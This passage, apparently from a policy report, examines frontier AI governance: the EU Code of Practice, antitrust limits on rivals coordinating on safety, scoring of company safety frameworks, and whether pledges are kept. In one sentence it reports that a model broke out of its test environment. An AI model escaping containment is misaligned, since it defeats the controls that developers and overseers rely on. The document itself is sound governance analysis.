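The European Commission drafted its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice much more publicly. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs in four working groups wrote the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Developers could lobby the chairs, but unlike coalition members, they were not approving their own text.

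The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties the Code covers began to apply.

The November draft was an outline with open questions for participants. Its list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By March, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that this made an important part of the law voluntary. The final text names four risks that every signatory with a model in the most capable class must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires signatories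 to assess whether other kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, are systemic.

The final Code shows that long negotiation can produce specific wording. It calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company can't find qualified evaluators. A company relying on the second exception must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The drafters were evidently responding to a worry that evaluators would be scarce, and outsiders can check whether a company met this condition.

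Wide participation did not satisfy everyone. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil-society participants often had to vote for questions in an app. The chairs had good reason to ask developers for facts that only they had, but could have published more of what they learned. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign, arguing that the Code went well beyond the AI Act. The process was also slow, taking over nine months, and the most capable models changed considerably in that time.

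Critics can fairly object that the Forum settles its documents in private, without the people who would suffer if those documents failed. But engineers will talk more freely about their weaknesses in a small private meeting than in front of 1,000 people. A coalition could collect its members' practices in private, as the Forum does, because secrecy is most useful when companies are describing their problems. It could then settle the recommendations in public, as the EU did, because secrecy is hardest to justify when companies are deciding how much to ask of themselves.

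### What competition law lets rivals agree

Antitrust law still applies when competitors meet to discuss safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who win damages under it can usually collect three times their losses. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most others, including most product standards, under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement harms competition overall.

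Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than many engineers would expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that "competition itself is unreasonable". A group can defend an agreement by showing that it makes a market work better, for instance by giving customers reliable information, but not by arguing that competition is dangerous. If AI companies agreed to slow down because a race makes everyone careless, their defence would be very close to the engineers' argument.

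Companies also get into legal trouble when someone rigs the process for setting a standard. *Allied Tube* (1988) concerned an American electrical code that a private fire-safety association wrote and many state and local governments adopted. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in walls, proposed that the code allow its product. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube alone signed up 155, including the wife of one of its sales directors. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

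The steel producers had kept to the association's rules, and argued that they were merely trying to influence legislation, which American antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was not a legislature and its members had commercial interests in the result. It accepted that private standards can bring benefits if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure stops members from using them to suppress rivals. An AI coalition should take these conditions seriously, because if three large developers write a safety test that only they can afford to run, a smaller developer may have a case even if the test is good.

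EU guidance gives drafters something closer to a checklist. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally be lawful if:

- anyone in the market can take part in writing it;
- the procedure for adopting it is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The Forum's papers clearly meet the third condition. The first two are harder to meet for a body that chooses its own members and doesn't publish drafts. A standard that fails a condition can still be legal, but the companies would have to show that it doesn't restrict competition or that its benefits outweigh the harm.

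In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the others. The companies had started with legitimate technical discussions, and the Commission told them that some of the work was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A safety coalition could have the same problem if its members treated a minimum standard as a promise not to exceed it.

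### The slowdown lawsuit and the request for a waiver

These questions became urgent on 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic could take the first step of Amodei's plan alone, by giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

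The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, and six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers will get less for their money. They trace the coordination to July, when senior staff at several developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

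The plaintiffs' main difficulty is probably proving an agreement. American courts generally won't infer one merely because rivals behave alike, and four executives' public support for an idea falls short of a plan with dates and limits. Rivals can still use public statements to signal their intentions to each other. If private messages showed the companies discussing which models to hold back, the plaintiffs' case would look much stronger.

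Huamani reports that Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Amodei and Altman may have been thinking of different conversations, since companies can compare test methods today with little legal risk, but comparing release schedules would carry a large legal risk.

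The request drew criticism in Washington. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Among outside critics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow.

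A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms, but it doesn't make Amodei's warning insincere or wrong.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought a standard-setting organisation could do useful safety work under existing law. Another warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third cited *Professional Engineers* and doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all, since every other social goal could then be raised in antitrust cases. At least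 one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope.

Several experts recommended business review letters. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process makes companies put their plan in writing and gives them some idea of the legal limits, though private plaintiffs can still sue. One expert added that the agencies would need to answer promptly, which matters when a new model comes out every few months.

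CEI, a free-market advocacy group, notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). CEI wants the update to cover AI safety, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants more certainty for joint standards and safety testing. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument about a waiver suggests.

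### Agreeing on a test and agreeing on a delay

The risk depends heavily on what the companies are agreeing to do. These invented agreements run roughly from safest to most dangerous in law:

| Agreement among rivals | What happens to competition | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same hacking test and publish the scores | Customers can compare models, and each company decides what to release | Low, if the test is open to all and optional |
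| Warn one another about jailbreaks within 72 hours | Products get safer, and companies still compete on everything else | Low, if the warnings leave out commercial plans |
| Release no model that fails the test | Some products stay off the market | Uncertain, and dependent on the evidence for the test and who wrote it |
| Release nothing before 1 June | Companies stop competing on new models until then | High |

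Suppose three companies have new models, and the first passes the shared test in January, the second in April and the third in June. If each company uses the test to decide for itself when to release, the first can release in January, and the other two have a strong reason to improve their safeguards quickly. If all three have agreed to wait until June, customers go without a safe model for five months, and the first company gains nothing from having been careful. For releases, a shared test is better safety policy than an agreed date, and it is also easier to defend in court.

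The third row is the difficult one because a common pass mark can in effect delay the release of any model that fails. Members would face less legal risk if outside experts set the mark from published evidence, smaller developers could take the test at a reasonable price, and each company made its own release decision. Members should also avoid discussing launch dates in meetings.

A release test can't do everything Amodei wants. He also worries about what models do inside a company during development, and about AI speeding up the research that produces the next model. A model that never reaches a customer can still break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did. Limiting the pace of development would take something much closer to the bottom row, and better drafting won't make that lawful.

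If the government sets the limit, companies can obey it without an agreement with their rivals, and under *Allied Tube* they remain free to ask for such a law. By November Amodei was asking for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI research done by AI.

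## Comparing frameworks and pledges

Legislators need to know what companies have already promised before they can write the kind of law Amodei wants. Companies made these promises in twelve safety frameworks and several joint pledges, which use different terms for the same things and vary enormously in detail. The simplest way to compare them is to list what each one contains.

### Listing what frameworks contain

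METR has compared company frameworks in this way since August 2024. It breaks them down into nine elements, quotes the relevant passages under each, and adds related parts of the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. It doesn't grade them. In the December 2025 version, METR found these elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
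| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

A company writing its first framework can use the list as an outline, with sample wording from competitors. Readers can also use it to identify frameworks that are a different kind of document. According to METR, those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. Cohere's framework covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which most other developers address in their ordinary policies.

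METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both releases and development. The non-profit SaferAI gave the same company 10% for its commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Both can be right, because METR checked whether the conditions exist, while SaferAI assessed how clear and binding they are.

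### How a weighted score works

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed one of the first systematic ways to grade frameworks. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F:

- **Credibility and robustness:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and would it still do so as circumstances changed?
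- **Feasibility, compliance and empowerment:** can staff follow it, will they, and do the people responsible have enough authority and resources?
- **Transparency and external scrutiny:** can outsiders see what the company is doing and examine it?

Alaga and colleagues didn't grade any companies. Their criteria cover the right subjects, but two careful reviewers could easily give the same framework a B and a D for robustness, because the word alone doesn't make clear which sentences to look for. Stelling and colleagues instead use 65 narrow criteria, each with its own checklist. This makes scoring more consistent, but someone then has to decide how much each criterion counts.

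Suppose a reviewer scores three invented companies on three criteria, and considers thresholds the most important.

| Criterion | Weight | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | 50% | 90% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Tested safeguards | 30% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Independent oversight | 20% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| **Weighted score** | | **62%** | **45.5%** | **57.5%** | **85.5%** |

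Alder's score is 90 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 = 62, which puts it first. The last column gives the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best available provision on every criterion. Each of the three could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that already exist.

A second reviewer who thinks thresholds are worthless without independent enforcement might swap the weights of thresholds and oversight. Although the frameworks themselves would be unchanged, Birch would rise from last to first with 65%, Cedar would stay at 57.5%, and Alder would drop to last with 38%.

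An average also lets a strength offset a weakness, which is questionable in safety. Alder has excellent thresholds but almost nobody to stop managers from ignoring them. If a third reviewer ranked each company by its lowest score, Cedar would come first with 50%, ahead of Birch with 25% and Alder with 10%. Each company comes first under one of the three methods, so the ranking depends as much on the reviewer's choice of method as on the companies.

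### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from Campos and colleagues' risk-management framework, which three members of the Stelling group had helped write. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them (mainly by setting a risk tolerance and paired indicators), treating them with safeguards, and governance.

SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, 50% that it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, along with suggestions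 for improvement.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
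| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** |

The peer ceiling is three times the median. The gap between them is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points, followed by 33 for treating risks, 31 for identifying them and 22 for analysing them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Companies can copy governance practices from banks and airlines, so low scores there may mean that they haven't done so. In risk analysis, even the best provisions score poorly, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

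Many of the strongest provisions would be easy for other companies to copy. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Naver commits to testing every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. OpenAI's board can reverse a management decision, and Microsoft gives designated senior executives responsibility for managing risks.

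However, for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A strict promise is easier to make if a company's models are far from a threshold, so the ceiling may overstate what the leading developers would find practical.

Almost every company does badly on several criteria. Nine of the twelve score 0% for looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, and none scores above 10%. Meta does much better at watching for new risks after release, with 63%. It promises to design new tests for threats its experts identify, but it would add a new threat to its risk assessment only once a model could carry out the whole scenario, which is late.

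No company scores above 22% for setting a risk tolerance. xAI defines serious misuse as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread losses from large-scale fraud. Neither company states what probability of such an outcome it would accept. Companies also don't set a measurable pass mark for their safeguards against misuse, like the 2.5% of determined groups in the earlier worked example. The highest score for setting one is 10%.

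Independent oversight is nearly as rare. Eight companies score 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven score 0% for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver clearly give a board committee responsibility for these risks. All twelve score 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company could add that promise to its framework in one sentence, so its absence probably reflects reluctance more than technical difficulty.

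### Weights, wording and practice

Under SaferAI's weights, a company could gain almost as much for expressing its leaders' commitment to managing risk as for setting a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse. The first criterion, "tone from the top", counts for about 0.83% of the overall score, and the second counts for about 0.85%. The similar weights are odd because a pass mark would do more to help outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release.

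The ranking is also sensitive to the weights. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally among the other dimensions, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI, one of the assessors, helped write G42's framework. G42's governance provisions may well be good, but it isn't surprising that a framework written with an assessor's help scores well. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, but the nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42 is harder to dismiss.

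Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could score the same passage differently. They assess only the frameworks themselves, not testing reports, research papers or internal practice. Amazon has the highest score for protecting its models against theft, 74%, compared with 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to the subject and names the company's encryption standards. This detail is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that Amazon's models are harder to steal.

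The criteria also reward a company for having a provision, whether or not it is a good one. A threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model can still score well, and so can a promise to hire an auditor, even if that auditor lacks the necessary skills. Detecting either problem would require internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. Repeating the exercise with the same criteria can at least reveal changes, and Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments during the study. A buyer or official using the scores should check which version was scored, then read the reasons given for the criteria they care about. The overall score doesn't measure how much of the danger a company has dealt with.

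### Is aviation a fair comparison?

SaferAI's criteria adapt practices that industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking developed over decades. An AI company could reasonably object to being graded by the standards of aviation, which has records from millions of flights and from crash investigations. Frontier AI has no comparable record from which to calculate how often safeguards fail.

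Stelling and colleagues reply that the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. They consider low scores natural in such a young field, but argue that regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same sort of assurance as other dangerous industries. They add that aviation could learn from its accidents, but some AI harms might be too large or irreversible to allow that. AI companies would then need to plan further ahead than airlines did, with less evidence to guide them.

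The comparison is fair for governance, because a company doesn't need failure statistics to appoint a risk officer, set up a board committee or let an auditor publish a conclusion.

Judging companies by their scores is less fair for risk analysis. Three of the criteria require increasingly precise statements of risk tolerance, and the most demanding requires numbers for both severity and probability. All twelve companies score 0% on it. A company could raise its score by stating a probability that nobody yet knows how to measure. A low score here is better read as a sign that research remains to be done than as evidence of negligence. Companies could still do part of this work now by saying which outcomes they consider intolerable and publishing the guesses behind their thresholds.

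A benchmark taken from older industries may also undervalue methods that suit AI better. For example, Anthropic's structured argument about misaligned models doesn't fit neatly into paired indicators. SaferAI's criteria allow some such arguments, but a company that managed risk well in an unfamiliar way could still receive a lower score.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including published documents, research, benchmark results, news reports and answers to a voluntary survey. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing to keep control of far more capable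 AI), governance, and information sharing.

Seven experts then graded the companies in each domain. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst in existential safety, where none got above a D+.

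The letter grades make some small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with 2.28 points, just short of the 2.3 it needed to keep its grade. If all seven experts counted equally, one expert grading OpenAI one step higher throughout would have added about 0.04 points (0.3 ÷ 7), enough for a C+.

Five companies appear in both comparisons:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
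|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

The Index and the study by Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same disagreement with an earlier edition of the Index and attribute it to their focus on written commitments, where Meta promises more on threat modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also gives credit for how companies test their models and share information, and Google DeepMind does much better than Meta at both.

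That can't be the whole explanation, because the Index also places Google DeepMind slightly ahead when it grades frameworks alone. The Index used some newer evidence, and its experts could judge a document as a whole, while SaferAI's researchers worked through a checklist. The difference on frameworks is small in both comparisons, so it doesn't support strong conclusions.

The Index is better at assessing companies whose conduct is worse than their written frameworks, or that have no framework. SaferAI can't score companies without one, which leaves out Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. But the Index's grades are harder to challenge because the experts' individual grades are confidential. A D could come from seven Ds or from a mixture of Bs and Fs. By contrast, Google DeepMind can point to any sentence in its framework that it thinks SaferAI has misread.

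For anyone revising a framework, the advice accompanying the grades is more useful than the grades themselves. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to specify who can halt a release independently of its executives. It urges Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds more measurable. SaferAI used a different method and found much the same faults. This agreement is better evidence than either ranking, although both groups relied partly on the same documents.

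### Five questions to ask about a pledge

Joint pledges are too short and general to need 65 criteria. Five questions cover most of what matters: who signed, what an outsider could see them do or fail to do, by what date they must do it, who checks, and what happens to a company that breaks its pledge.

Leaders agreed a text in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch page lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies. The companies on the Dutch list include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or Nvidia. Neither the United States nor China signed.

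It is even less clear which companies have committed to the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and further confidential discussions led to ten principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published by the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, describes people from these and other companies only as contributors, a much weaker commitment than signing.

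The table applies the five questions to both texts, the Seoul commitments and the White House's Joint Commitment.

| Pledge | Signers | Duties an outsider could check | Dates | Who checks | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework | By the February 2025 summit | Nobody in particular | None stated |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 companies | Appoint an outside auditor and set up a safety team | 31 December 2026, added later | An auditor that each company hires | None stated |
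| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies, on the Dutch list | Publish test findings in a standard format and have a way to shut models down | None | Outside evaluators "where appropriate", and national authorities | None stated |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Disputed | None announced | None announced | Nobody announced | None |

The signers of the Paris declaration agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a comparable form and to create a public repository for them. The repository could include red-teaming methods and stress test results. This would make it easier to compare results such as OpenAI's and SecureBio's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra.

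Developers also promise a means of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but it doesn't cover downloaded copies of models from companies such as Mistral, which can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. The declaration acknowledges that people may strip the safeguards from downloadable models and calls the problem important, but doesn't assign anyone to solve it.

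Other promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside evaluation could argue that it already complies. Signers also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This could become the strongest promise, but only in countries where an authority adopts a demanding standard. Signers also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

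The governments accept duties too, including a duty to provide secure channels for whistleblowers to report concerns without fear of retaliation. If the governments set up these channels, employees at an AI company could use them even if their employer ignored the rest of the declaration.

The Dumfries House Principles are meant to help people ask the right questions when AI creates new dilemmas, not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation. They would do badly on almost any test of enforceability. They call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also include keeping humans responsible for the most consequential decisions.

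Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) confirms that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, but suggests that people could later cite them against the companies. This is modestly useful, and works best when the wording is specific enough for a company's conduct to contradict it, since few companies will admit to having been imprudent. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to put them into practice, including by clarifying who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.

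Of the four pledges, Seoul's had the clearest test because anyone could quickly check whether a company had published a framework by the next summit. The resulting frameworks were often weak, as SaferAI's scores show, but outsiders could evaluate them. The Paris signers could make their pledge similarly easy to check by naming a host for the repository and a date for the first results.

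## Checking whether companies keep their commitments

Most commitments are harder to check than the Seoul promise to publish a framework. If a company promises to test its models rigorously or guard them against theft, outsiders usually can't see whether it does. Anyone checking such a promise first has to restate it so that evidence could show whether the company kept it.

### From a promise to a verdict

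Checking whether a company has kept a commitment takes four steps: turning the promise into an observable act, establishing the deadline, listing the evidence that would show whether the company met it, and marking the promise kept, broken or unverifiable. A good example to practise on is Anthropic's promise, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023, to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months.

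1. The act is finishing a full round of tests. Starting one doesn't count.
2. The deadline is three months after the previous round.
3. The evidence is a pair of dated test records. Outsiders would struggle to reconstruct these dates, but in October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its own compliance.
4. The verdict is "broken", because Anthropic reported finishing its latest round three days late.

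The three extra days hardly matter, and Anthropic says its teams used them to improve the tests. More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same review that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several tries and keeping the best answer, so they could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely. A checker should record both that a breach happened and how much it mattered.

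Counting known breaches can penalize companies for admitting them. Suppose one company reviews ten promises in public and admits to breaking two, while another publishes evidence that it kept five of its ten and stays silent about the rest. The second company has no known breaches, but half of its promises are unverifiable. A fair scorecard would show how many promises each company kept, how many it broke and how many are unverifiable. Alternatively, its publishers could warn companies in advance that they will count silence after a certain date as a breach.

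### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked sixteen companies: the seven that made commitments to President Biden in July 2023, eight that joined in September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. The commitment on research into risks to society became four of these indicators, including whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To meet that indicator, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

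The researchers used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole group discussed the others. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, so the companies could also have understood the commitments differently in good faith.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
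|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was 53%. (Adobe's 37% may be a misprint, because the averages in the study only work out if it scored 50%.)

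Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. This average is inflated because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks. The eight that did averaged 84%, including Apple, which scored 0%.

The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights. The study gives 22.9% elsewhere, but that figure doesn't fit the individual scores. Eleven companies scored 0%, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored 0%. These low scores are surprising because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them.

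A company could score zero in this study without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and the other seven could be kept in private. The researchers gave 224 zeros, and the scores don't show how many were breaches and how many were unverifiable. To score on sharing information with governments, a company had to show publicly that it was sharing information privately. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did so, by announcing testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

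Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But at least one company had disclosed something under each of the three indicators for protecting model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The points that companies did score also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned its child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Companies may also have been doing some of these things before they made any commitments.

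The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. The study can't show whether membership raised their scores, because all six were also among the first seven companies to sign and they include the leading American developers. Companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, but that accounts for only about 3 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

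Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. For the six signers of the White House's Joint Commitment, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. Outsiders could then at least start to check many promises that they currently can't verify.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments

METR keeps a list of what the twenty signers of the Seoul commitments have published:

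| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| A draft at first, then a finished framework | xAI |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

xAI is the clearest case of lateness. It had only a draft when the deadline arrived in February 2025, which is how METR listed it at the time, and it finished the document that August. The six companies in the last row have missed the deadline altogether. The Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, to publish a full framework in July 2026. Mistral nevertheless joined the Paris Call in November, taking on new promises before it had kept an old one.

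Inflection's missing framework is less worrying than Mistral's because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the summit.

The count also depends on what the companies had promised. Twelve of the twenty have published a safety framework, but signers had also agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Only nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, though the commitments allowed other kinds. A week after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that most of the original sixteen signers, including Meta, had not fully kept the promise.

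### Promises that change

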